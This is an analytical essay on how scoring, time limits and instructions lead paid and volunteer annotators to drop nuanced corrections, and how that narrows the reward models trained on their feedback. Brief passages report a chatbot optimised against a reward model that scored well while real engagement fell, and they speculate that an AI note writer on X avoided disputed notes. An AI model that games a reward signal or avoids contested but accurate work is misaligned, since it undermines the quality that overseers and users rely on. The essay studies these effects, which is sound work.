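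Reporting on OpenAI's contractors suggests a different fear, that of being caught using AI to do the work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how contractors choose a task from a dashboard, read a real ChatGPT user's prompt and summarise what the user wanted. They then rate and critique a set of replies. The instructions define an excellent reply as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a clear, suitably warm style. Other contractors review this work, partly to catch people who used AI to do it. In a second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) quotes a contractor who said using AI was "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. If that is right, a contractor is unlikely to lose the job over a single disputed critique, although it may still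 hurt their standing.

Checking for AI use could also discourage expert feedback. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. A pharmacist who knows the kidney advice by heart and writes it up in two minutes might look more suspicious than someone who spends ten minutes checking a date. The guidance tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, so the pharmacist would not learn what had gone wrong. It also tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue, which should reduce false accusations.

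Some annotators give bad feedback for reasons that have little to do with how companies score it. One contractor, who shared what they presented as a termination letter, had turned to AI for "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Another, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random without paying attention, or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training.

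### Deadlines and pay per task

The raters who spoke to the Guardian also said the time allowed for each task had shrunk, for one from 30 minutes to 15. In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% said they skipped or escalated tasks for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week.

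The tasks annotators skip for lack of time are probably those that need the most thought. The developer loses nothing, and may gain, if a skipped task goes to someone with more time or knowledge. But if it returns to a queue where everyone has the same five minutes, the developer gets feedback from whoever is most willing to rush.

A time limit can also turn hourly pay into something close to a piece rate. A rater at Telus, another of Google's suppliers, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that ten minutes spent on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay. Other Telus workers reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, the task would pay about $1.17, or $7 per hour worked. A pharmacist on these terms would not be paid for the time spent adding the kidney warning. A former Outlier worker said that on some projects, a task expired at its time limit and paid nothing. On one such project, the worker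 had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't, which rewards trying attacks that already work over looking for new ones.

In its advice to companies that buy annotation, the employer Mercor also warns that people paid by the task will always have an incentive to choose easier and shorter tasks, which skews the data. Paying more for harder tasks is difficult to maintain, partly because someone has to decide how hard each one is. Mercor thinks hourly pay largely removes the incentive, though slight pressure may remain "depending on how you measure annotator performance".

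Mercor has a commercial interest in this advice. It sells annotation on a "cost-plus" basis, taking a fixed percentage of what the annotator earns, so it makes more money when annotators work longer or at higher rates. Its own recruitment follows the same model, with the job listing *PhD Student / Graduate* offering $40 to $45 an hour for writing prompts and revising a model's answers. Mercor acknowledges that hourly pay gives annotators no reason to work quickly, and that vendors may recommend people who are more qualified than the job requires. It gives no data on how much the mix of tasks changes under either scheme. Its reasoning matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but this is weak evidence for the model because the model favours what Mercor sells.

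Mercor's warning is also about which tasks annotators choose, not what they report once they have started. Some of Mercor's other suggestions could also bring the original problem back. One is to cap the paid time for each task, which Mercor notes discourages people from taking on complex work. Another is to vary per-task pay by quality, which needs an objective measure of quality and will probably lead to disputes.

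Even annotators with regular jobs can prefer easy work. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for companies developing self-driving cars. Several said they preferred tasks that took less time, which the paper attributes to unrealistic targets, not laziness. The annotators had daily or weekly targets for quantity and accuracy. Companies often set the quantity target at the average speed of a test group, then raised it once most people could meet it. One annotator's daily target rose in steps from 30 images to 65. The target was the same whether annotators drew boxes around a few objects or marked every tree, road and pavement in an image.

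The interviews are good evidence of a motive but not of a change in the data. Team leads handed out each day's images, so annotators could not choose easy tasks even if they preferred them. Quality analysts sent rejected work back the next morning, and redoing it did not count towards that day's target. Meeting the target earned no bonus, but redoing work still took time, so the deadline and the score together gave annotators a reason to submit whatever the analyst would accept at the first attempt.

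### Instructions and the client's expected answer

An annotator may leave out a nuanced correction because the job does not include it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite a change Google made in late 2024. Raters could previously skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training would now check the year and the writing in the medicine answer and leave the dosing advice alone. The feedback would consist of safe corrections even if the rater was honest, had plenty of time and had no score to worry about.

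Instructions can also lead annotators to use a model instead of doing their own research. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, about anything they didn't know instead of spending an hour looking it up. OpenAI's contractors could lose their jobs for doing much the same thing. Two annotators with the same knowledge and pay could therefore give quite different feedback because their employers gave them different instructions.

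Academic interview studies suggest that many annotators see their job as finding the answer the client wants. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli and colleagues visited annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria and carried out 24 interviews, including some with managers elsewhere and engineers who use annotated data. Their central finding, which they call the imposition of meaning, is that when people disagreed about how to label an image, managers usually settled it by passing down the client's view, although teams sometimes reached agreement among themselves and some annotators resisted.

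The Argentine company paid a regular wage equivalent to $1.70 an hour, while the Bulgarian one paid freelancers by the picture and sometimes by the annotation. Both showed deference to the client, so piece rates do not seem necessary to produce it. The comparison is rough because the companies also differed in size, country and type of worker, but it suggests that a developer who switched to hourly pay might still receive answers that annotators had fitted to its expectations.

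Miceli and Posada reached a similar conclusion in a study of Latin America, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). They interviewed 10 workers at an Argentine company and 33 on three platforms in Venezuela, along with managers and clients, and examined the clients' instructions. They argue that the instructions reflect the client's view of the world, and that people who depend on the income learn to follow them without objection. These workers resemble Prendergast's yes-men, except that they may have no private opinion to suppress, since their job is to match the guidelines if those define the right answer.

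Annotators who do object and give nuanced feedback may find that nobody acts on it. One of the Indian annotators in *Whose AI Dream?* had to label grass beside a road. The client rejected the work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. The annotator pointed out that the distinction made no difference where a fence would keep a self-driving car away from the grass, but the company dismissed the point. Only one of the 25 annotators described a client adopting a suggestion, to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labelling tool.

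Many annotators also know too little about a project to judge which corrections matter. In Bulgaria, Ali briefed other annotators on a project about damaged cars and checked their work every day, but did not know what the client wanted the pictures for and had not asked. Huang and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers what would have helped when they were unsure of the best answer. The most common choice was the purpose of the question (69%), followed by context (50%) and the platform that would use the annotations (35%). One worker complained that customers often gave only "super basic, obvious examples". Annotators can learn from such examples which safe corrections a checker will accept, but they have to guess about the rest.

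The survey did not ask what workers did when they were unsure. Some may have guessed what the customer wanted, while others may have given their honest opinion or abandoned the task. If an annotator leaves out the kidney warning because they don't know whether the reader is a doctor or a patient, one sentence in the guidelines could restore the warning without a change in pay.

### Motives and frequencies

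Interviews can reveal corrections that an annotator considered but left out, which don't appear in the finished data. The pharmacist can say whether they missed the dosing problem, ran out of time or expected a rejection. Interviews can also reveal mechanisms that nobody had thought to test, such as the consensus meetings at GlobalLogic.

People's accounts of their own motives are imperfect. An annotator who skimmed an answer out of boredom may prefer to blame the timer. Workers may also be wrong about what would change their behaviour. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 73% said that bonuses would make them put in more effort, but several experiments found that small bonuses made little or no difference. Workers' accounts are more convincing when they include a detail that others can check. For example, the Indian annotators' preference for easy tasks is easier to attribute to targets because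 the target was the same for quick and slow work.

Interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers through its contractors, according to one estimate in The Nation. Ten of them, or 160 people across 28 employers, could represent the rest only if researchers had picked them at random. In the union's survey, 36% of respondents found their metrics very unclear, but that figure therefore describes only the people who answered, and the usual margin of error doesn't apply.

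Different ways of finding workers can produce very different populations. In the union's survey, 45% of respondents had no other job. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, an article about research on European data workers, reports that about 8% depend completely on this work as their main income. The two measures differ, but the gap matters because a threat to someone's access to work should affect them more when they have no other means of support. A researcher who recruited mainly from one of these groups could greatly overestimate or underestimate the pressure to make safe corrections.

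Paid surveys have a further problem, because the respondents are doing one more task for money. Huang and colleagues discarded 59 of their 207 responses as spam or incomplete. About 70% of the remaining respondents said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had put the platform's median wage at $1.77 an hour. The researchers also admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97%. This excluded anyone whose disputed answers had pulled their rate below that level, so the survey missed some of the people whom scoring had hurt most.

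Watching annotators at work avoids some of these problems. For *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a researcher spent 160 hours at two annotation centres, sitting beside people as they worked and talking to 30 annotators, 8 team leads and 7 managers. An observer can see an annotator hesitate over a label and ask about it at once, instead of relying on the annotator's memory months later. But the researcher needed the company's permission to be there, and annotators may be more careful, or less candid, when a visitor is watching.

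## Records from platforms that score contributors

Platforms that score contributors often keep a record of every submission, made with no researcher present. Researchers have closely studied two such records, both from systems that pay no wages. In the ESP game, players earned points for labelling images. On Community Notes, volunteers write corrections to posts on the social network X, and their standing depends on how other people rate those corrections.

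A platform may publish few nuanced contributions because people have stopped making them, which is displacement, or because the platform has hidden them. The same ambiguity exists in a filtered annotation dataset.

### Matching words in the ESP game

In the ESP game, two strangers who cannot communicate see the same image and type words to describe it. Once both have typed the same word, it becomes a label for the image and they move on to the next. In an example from Liu and Miao's *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016), one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", the other types "handbag" and "purse", and the pair scores on "purse". Each pair has two and a half minutes for 15 images and gets the same number of points for every match, whatever the word. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played and produced more than 50 million labels.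 Google ran its own version from 2006 to 2011.

The scoring is a form of output agreement, but players can try as many words as they like and choose which to try first. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, Jain and Parkes (2013) model a player as first choosing how hard to think, then choosing what order to type the words in. With low effort, a player thinks of only the more common words that fit the image, while high effort can bring up any word that fits. If one player types the shared word second and the other types it fifth, they match at the fifth word. Because time is short, both want to match as early as possible.

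Jain and Parkes prove that it is an equilibrium for both players to make little effort and type the most common words first, whatever the word frequencies, as long as some words are more common than others. For a picture of a Victorian house, a player does better to start with "building" than with "Victorian", because the partner is more likely to have thought of "building". Low effort is the best reply even to a partner who thinks hard and types common words first, because common words still come to that partner's mind more often than rare ones.

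Effort doesn't count against players in the model, so they choose common words only because a partner is more likely to accept them. Likewise, the pharmacist already knows the kidney advice and leaves it out because a generalist might reject it.

Jain and Parkes also consider players who are in no hurry and want to match on the rarest word they can. These players do best by typing their rarest words first. Thinking hard is then an equilibrium too, if word frequencies follow the usual pattern in English and each step towards a rarer word adds the same number of points. To award points this way, the designer would need to know which words fit each image and how common they are, which is the information the game is meant to collect. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and adjusting them as more people play.

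The labels people produced look much as the theory predicts. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic describe a program they wrote that played without looking at the images, using what it had learned about which labels tend to occur together. It matched its human partner on 69% of images. According to Jain and Parkes's summary of this work, 81% of images labelled "guy" also had the label "man", which adds almost nothing. Google had tried giving more points for more descriptive labels, but Weber and colleagues thought the difference in points was too small.

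These figures do not show what players would have typed under another scoring rule. The game also keeps only the first word that both players type. Someone who tries "Victorian", then "gabled", then "house" may leave only "house" in the record, so the game could have discarded more specific words. To measure displacement, a researcher would need every word each player typed, matched or not, under at least two scoring rules.

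The game's designers tried to get more specific labels with a list of taboo words. Once enough pairs had matched on a word for an image, later pairs saw that word listed as taboo and could no longer score with it. If "house" and "building" were on the list, players had to think of other words, but these were often predictable. Weber and colleagues' program did better on images with at least one taboo word, matching its partner on 81% of them, because it could use the taboo words as clues.

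Human players seem to use the same clues. In *Don't Look Here*, Bodoff and Vaknin (2013) recruited 40 volunteers and randomly assigned half of them to see the taboo list throughout. The others learned that a word was taboo only if they typed it. The average similarity in meaning between the players' words and the taboo words was 0.21 for players who could see the list and 0.18 for those who could not. The list was meant to increase variety, but showing it partly reduced variety, since the labels collected for each image were also more alike when the list was visible (0.24 against 0.17).

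The first difference is small, and it looks more certain than it is because the statistical test treats 572 results from 40 people as independent. Seeing "dog" may have made players think of "animal", or they may have guessed that their partner would think of "animal" after seeing the same list, which is a sensible way to win a matching game. In either case, banning the most obvious contributions may only move people to the next most obvious. For example, a developer who stopped paying for corrected dates might get corrected spellings instead of better dosing advice.

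### How Community Notes scores a note and its writer

Community Notes comes closer to annotation, because contributors write corrections in their own words and often disagree about them. Twitter (now X) launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading can propose a short note to go beneath it. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and an algorithm determines whether everyone else on X sees it.

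Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the formula at the centre of the algorithm. It predicts the rating $r_{un}$ that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the same for every rating. The rater intercept $h_u$ is higher for people who tend to rate everything as helpful. The rater's viewpoint $f_u$ and the note's viewpoint $g_n$ are positions on a single scale, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The algorithm estimates these positions from patterns in people's ratings, not from questions about their politics. The note intercept $i_n$ measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for their viewpoints. X shows the note if $i_n$ is at least 0.4 and labels it "Not Helpful" if $i_n$ is below −0.05. Most notes fall between the two.

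Suppose $\mu$ is 0.3, every rater intercept is 0, and raters have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. If everyone on one side rates a note 1 and everyone on the other side rates it 0, the formula fits these ratings exactly with $g_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0.2$, so X hides the note. The result is the same if nine out of ten raters come from the side that likes it, even though 90% of the ratings are then favourable. A note that averages 0.8 on both sides has $g_n = 0$ and $i_n = 0.5$, and X shows it. (In practice the algorithm also penalises large values, which keeps the intercept of a note with few ratings close to zero.)

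This rule is stricter than a majority vote because a majority from one side is not enough. An accurate note on a divisive subject may therefore stay hidden however many people support it.

In September 2022 the platform began tying contributors' standing to these results. Contributors now have a Rating Impact score, which rises when their ratings agree with a note's eventual verdict and falls when they don't. Newcomers must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers can no longer submit notes if at least three of their five most recent ones are labelled "Not Helpful". Notes that never receive enough ratings for a verdict do not count towards the three. The rule therefore gives writers a reason to avoid notes that many people will reject, but not notes that people will ignore.

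### Which notes X shows

X shows only about one note in ten. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) covers the full set of 2.75 million notes, with data up to June 2026. Of the notes written since January 2024, 9.4% had the "Helpful" label, 87.1% still needed more ratings, and about 3.5% were "Not Helpful". The share that X shows has mostly fallen since May 2024.

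X is less likely to show notes on contested subjects. Alimohammadi and colleagues sorted notes by topic and compared roughly 20 weeks before and after 1 October 2022, when the new rules on standing began to take effect. They counted national politics, the war in Ukraine and COVID-19, among others, as controversial. Before the change, about 6% of posts on both contested and uncontested subjects got a first note that X later showed. Afterwards the figure was 12.6% for contested subjects and 19.9% for uncontested ones. Both rose partly because the platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. The comparison is several years old, but Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research from 2026 suggesting that the system still shows too few notes on polarising subjects.

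This gap is evidence of selection by the algorithm. At the later rates, contested subjects would make up only about 39% of visible notes (12.6 out of 32.5) even if writers covered both kinds of subject equally. A reader of X might then wrongly conclude that writers prefer easy subjects.

Whether a post gets a visible note depends on how hard its claim is to check, as well as on how controversial it is. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each of which had at least one proposed note. They asked 382 people how hard the claims would be to check. Posts judged easiest had a 9.3% chance of getting a visible note, compared with 5.0% for those judged hardest. Writers had proposed about as many notes for the hard claims as for the easy ones (p = 0.70 for the difference). But the leading note on a post received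 about 6.5 fewer ratings for each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale, and X doesn't show a note without enough ratings.

Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid the effort of judging difficult notes. If so, raters are choosing the easier work, but writers are not. The study does not link raters' choices to their Rating Impact scores, so it provides evidence about effort but not about scoring. The sample also leaves out posts for which nobody proposed a note, so if writers avoided the hardest claims altogether, those claims would be missing from the data.

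Not every hidden note is good. Notes on harder claims had fewer links to sources, and raters more often marked them as missing key points. Some would probably have stayed hidden no matter how many ratings they received.

### Whether contributors change what they do

Alimohammadi and colleagues come closest to showing displacement. In the 12 weeks after the new rules, the share of posts receiving new notes that were on contested subjects was 3.4 percentage points lower. This figure covers all notes written, whether or not X showed them, so how the algorithm selects notes to show cannot directly explain the difference.

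Other changes could explain it. The news was different in those 12 weeks, and so were the contributors, because the platform widened access after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The topic labels are also unreliable. The main method could not assign a topic to 64% of notes, and when both it and a language model assigned one, their labels matched only about 11% of the time. When the researchers looked at ratings instead of notes, every method showed a move away from contested subjects, but its size varied. The contested share fell from 90% to 85% by the main method, and from 78% to 50% by one of the language models.

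Alimohammadi and colleagues ran a stronger test by following the same people over time. They took 1,052 raters who had been active before the change and divided them by viewpoint into a majority and a minority. Minority raters had more to fear from a score based on agreement, particularly on contested notes. The share of their ratings that went to contested notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters (p = 0.028). They did not rate fewer notes overall, so they seem to have moved to safer subjects instead of leaving.

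This is what displacement would look like among raters, although the study did not repeat the test for writers. Musk's purchase came within weeks of the new rules, and people on opposite political sides may have reacted to it differently, so comparing the majority with the minority cannot separate those reactions from the effect of the scores.

Raters may also have begun to judge notes differently. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as people rating notes the way they expected others to. But over the same period, the formula's error in predicting ratings in general one week ahead rose by 76%. The correlation would also have weakened if ratings had become more erratic for any reason.

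It is also unclear whether rejection makes writers stop, though many do stop. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. To test whether having a note shown makes a difference, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time writers whose notes scored just above and just below the threshold of 0.4. Notes this close to the threshold should be of similar quality, so any sharp difference in what their writers did next would probably be due to whether X showed the note.

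About 69% of writers whose first note narrowly missed being shown went on to write a second. Having the first note shown raised this share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one. The comparison does not cover notes labelled "Not Helpful", which are the ones that threaten a writer's access.

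Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues measured whether people wrote again, but not what they wrote about. Because X publishes the notes, ratings and code, researchers could use the same method to look for displacement. They could take writers whose notes scored just below −0.05 and those just above it, and compare the subjects of their next few notes. If the writers with a "Not Helpful" verdict moved to less contested subjects, the verdict would be the likely cause. If they kept the same subjects but more of them left, the share of contested notes could still fall, as it could when a strict threshold causes specialists to leave an annotation project.

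### AI note writers

Since 2025, X has also accepted notes written by AI systems. Human contributors still decide which of these notes appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that a handful of AI systems now write most of the notes X shows, and that the human contribution is far below its peak.

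An early proposal for this arrangement, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), gave people the work that AI might do badly. Human writers would cover breaking news, niche topics that need deep knowledge, and subjects that automated writers overlook. There is little public evidence of how subjects have been divided between human and automated writers in practice.

In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.1% of notes by its AI writer earned the "Helpful" label, against 18.0% of human notes, and 1.1% were labelled "Not Helpful", against 4.1% of human notes. These figures are weak evidence that the AI writer avoided disputes. A writer that did so might well receive few "Helpful" labels and very few "Not Helpful" ones, but the AI's notes also tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings, which makes either label less likely.

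AI writers make later records harder to interpret. If they mostly correct simple errors, the share of nuanced notes on X will fall even if no person has changed what they write. If people respond by turning to harder errors, the share of nuanced notes among those written by people will rise for reasons unrelated to scoring. Any search for displacement in data from after the middle of 2025 would first have to separate AI-written notes from those written by people.

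### Differences from paid annotation

Volunteers on Community Notes choose their own posts, while annotators usually receive their items from the platform and choose mainly what to say about them. The ESP game is a closer comparison in this respect, because it supplied the images and, although players could pass on a difficult one, they mainly chose which words to type. Its main lesson is that people rewarded for matches have a reason to offer what others will think of first. This should also apply wherever a platform scores written feedback by agreement.

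The ESP game has milder penalties, however. A player whose word fails to match loses a few seconds, while an annotator can lose standing over a rejected correction.

Community Notes has a rule about access that resembles those on annotation platforms, but its writers are volunteers and have much less to lose. Around 40,000 people a month write notes, although X hides about nine in ten notes. Many seem to want to correct people they disagree with. Some kept writing even when a fault in May 2025 hid all notes on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. An annotator who needs the income might give up disputed corrections after far fewer rejections, so the volunteers' persistence is weak evidence that paid annotators would persist.

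Difficult notes fail on Community Notes because no rater has to read them. This problem should carry over less to annotation platforms, which can assign a reviewer to every correction. The reviewer may still hurry or lack the knowledge to judge the correction, but will at least give a verdict.

Some paid workers also earn points. For *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) paid students by the hour to label how clearly Mount Fuji was visible in webcam images, and ran some sessions with a leaderboard. In the two most similar sessions, the typical student worked for 118 minutes with the leaderboard available and 95 minutes without it, and agreed with a reference annotator about half the time in both. The researchers did not assign students to sessions at random, and the session with the leaderboard was open for longer. Students could only choose from five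 fixed labels, so they could not replace a nuanced remark with a safe one.

Developers could separate selection from displacement more easily than outside researchers can on X, because they can keep the corrections that reviewers reject, with each annotator's name and the date. If the finished dataset contains few dosing corrections but many were rejected, the reviewers are removing them. If annotators used to submit such corrections and stopped after several rejections, displacement is the more likely explanation.

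## Reward-modelling studies: what narrower feedback does to the model

Even if annotators have stopped submitting dosing corrections, the trained model gets worse only if it would have learned something from them. Researchers have tested parts of this by training reward models on different selections of the same feedback. They varied the data, not the annotators' pay, so their results are evidence about the effects of losing nuanced feedback, whatever the cause.

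### A two-feature example

Displacement affects a trained model most directly through edits. In some projects, annotators can improve the answer they prefer, and the developer can then train on the original and edited versions as a pair. If annotators edit only dates and spellings, the two versions differ in nothing else.

Suppose the true quality of an answer is

$$q = a + 5f$$

where $a$ is its visible accuracy and $f$ is how well it fits the particular patient. The reward model has to estimate the two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. In the Bradley-Terry formula, only the gap between two scores matters:

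$$r_A - r_B = w_1(a_A - a_B) + w_2(f_A - f_B)$$

If the two answers in every pair fit the patient equally well, the second term is always zero. Any value of $w_2$ then explains the annotators' choices just as well as any other. Developers usually add a penalty for large weights, called regularisation, which pushes $w_2$ to zero. With enough data $w_1$ ends up close to 1, so the reward model scores visible accuracy correctly but gives no weight to how well an answer fits the patient.

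| Answer | $a$ | $f$ | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dates right, no kidney warning | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| One date wrong, kidney warning included | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The reward model gives the first answer a 73% chance of being better, but an annotator who judged by true quality would choose the second about 98% of the time.

Optimisation makes the error larger. Suppose the language model writes several drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The drafts vary in how accurate their dates are and how well they suit the patient, and each feature follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The result depends on whether drafts with accurate dates also tend to suit the patient.

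| Drafts | Reward of the chosen draft | True quality, correlation −0.3 | True quality, correlation 0 | True quality, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 | −0.9 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

If dates and references take up space that the dosing advice needs, the correlation between the two may be negative. When it is below −0.2, more optimisation raises the reward but makes the answers worse. With no correlation, the answers improve, but less than they would with a correctly weighted reward model, which would have reached about 12.8 from 100 drafts. With a positive correlation, the answers gain much of the benefit even though nobody trained the model to take patients into account.

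*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that Meta optimised for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on user traffic gave version 12 a win rate of 70.7%, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. Meta blamed overfitting to the reward model, so the case illustrates the effect of optimisation rather than of narrow feedback. In a later experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, and the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages. A chatbot's overuse of a superficial feature is therefore weak evidence that annotators rewarded that feature.

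The two-feature example is extreme because no pair differs in fitness for the patient. A model with only two weights needs just a few pairs that do. If 100 pairs differed by 0.2 in $f$ and not at all in $a$, the estimate of $w_2$ would have a standard error of about 1.1, which is small enough to tell 5 from 0. If the nuanced share of 100,000 pairs fell from 5% to 1%, 1,000 nuanced pairs would still remain. Real reward models need many more, since they have to learn from text what suits a patient, across thousands of medicines and conditions.

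Comparisons can also fail when annotators expect a generalist to check their work. The developer chooses the pairs, so the two answers may differ in fitness, but the annotators may still choose by the dates. The labels then imply that $w_2$ is zero, and collecting more of them only narrows the uncertainty around that estimate.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. Their method automatically discovers features and describes each pair of answers by a handful of them. They call the features that differ within a dataset's pairs its measurable preferences, and the features that predict annotators' choices its expressed preferences. Two of the datasets they studied, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and these answers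 differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four deliberately diverse answers, which differed in content. A dataset can thus lack information about a feature because of how its answers were generated, before any annotator sees them.

The same study found that in LMArena, where members of the public compare models, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points after allowing for length. These voters don't depend on a score for their income, so a preference for such superficial features can arise without a pay scheme. The method would not have detected the dosing problem, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers.

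Developers could also ask annotators which features matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* tests this in a mushroom-foraging task, where people say whether colour, shape or weight influenced their choice. A pharmacist could likewise say that the kidney warning influenced theirs, but one who fears how a generalist will judge it has as much reason to leave it out here as in a critique.

### Training on comparisons that divide annotators

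Scoring annotators by agreement favours comparisons on which everyone gives the same answer. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested what reward models learn from such comparisons. They took nearly 65,000 existing human choices between summaries of Reddit posts and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one chosen at random.

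The reward model trained on comparisons with a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 new comparisons, and the one trained on comparisons with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The new comparisons were a random sample with mixed levels of agreement, which may have favoured training sets with a similar mix.

Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that a reward model ranked the summaries exactly as the experts did. Relevance means choosing the important content, and consistency means matching the facts in the source.

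| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

This is the closest thing to a real version of the two-feature example. The reward model trained on comparisons that everyone agreed on learned to check facts against a source, but it learned less about which content matters. However, training on comparisons with a spread of agreement reduced the correlation with consistency by more than half. The high-agreement set would have been better for a developer who mainly wanted correct facts, while the random set did reasonably well on everything.

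When Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summariser, the spread again gave the best results. They scored the summaries by counting words shared with a reference summary, which is a poor test of nuance.

The study attributes low agreement largely to closeness in quality. Annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair of similar summaries, while all 22 chose the same summary in another pair. The study therefore supports keeping hard comparisons in the training data. It is less relevant to a pharmacist who sees a large difference that the other annotators miss. The results for the lowest-agreement set also suggest that disagreement has little value in itself.

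*CharacterFlywheel*, a more recent paper from Meta, found that training reward models only on pairs where annotators agreed had almost no effect either way. Three annotators judged each pair of chatbot replies. Meta trained reward models on the unanimous pairs only, on every label including conflicting ones, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. Tested on unanimous pairs, the three versions of one type of reward model scored 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% respectively, compared with 66.8% without this training. The unanimous training set was smaller, so each of its pairs may have been more useful. Meta warns that engagement is subjective and that factual work may need stricter agreement.

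The choice of test matters as much as the choice of training data. When test pairs had a single random label, training seemed to bring little or no improvement because the labels were so noisy. Meta concludes that developers should test on unanimous pairs. Such pairs give a stable measurement, but if annotators agreed only about dates, a reward model that could no longer judge what suits a patient could still score well.

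### The case for filtering

Many disputed labels are wrong. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of choices between chatbot answers. They compared each human label with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. On 7.1% of the pairs, none of the models matched the human label, and on a further 18.7%, only one to three did. Just over a quarter of the human labels therefore matched few or none of the models' choices.

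To find out why, three annotators re-examined 160 pairs and explained their judgements. They could also mark both answers as good or both as bad, options the original annotators lacked. Yeh and colleagues then looked at the pairs where all eight reward models and a majority of the new annotators contradicted the original label. They attributed 64% of these to plain mislabelling. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The original annotator had chosen the answer that suggested board games again.

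Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the data. They reversed labels that the whole committee rejected and kept the subjective cases. They also removed a group of harmlessness pairs in which both answers were often bad. GPT-4o judged that a Llama model trained on the cleaned data beat or tied one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 test prompts.

This is good evidence that filtering can help, but the figure combines wins and ties, and an AI judge may favour the same answers as the committee. More importantly for nuanced feedback, reversing a correct label does more damage than deleting it. If a pharmacist chose the answer with the kidney warning and all eight reward models scored the other one higher, the cleaned data would train the model to leave the warning out.

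Majority filters can have the same result. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to grade each pair of answers from −3 to 3, then averaged the three most similar grades. If a pharmacist gives 3 because the answer with the warning is much better, and three other annotators give −1, the filter discards the 3 and records a unanimous slight preference for the wrong answer. If two pharmacists gave 3 and two others gave −1, the grades would be too far apart and the filter would drop the pair.

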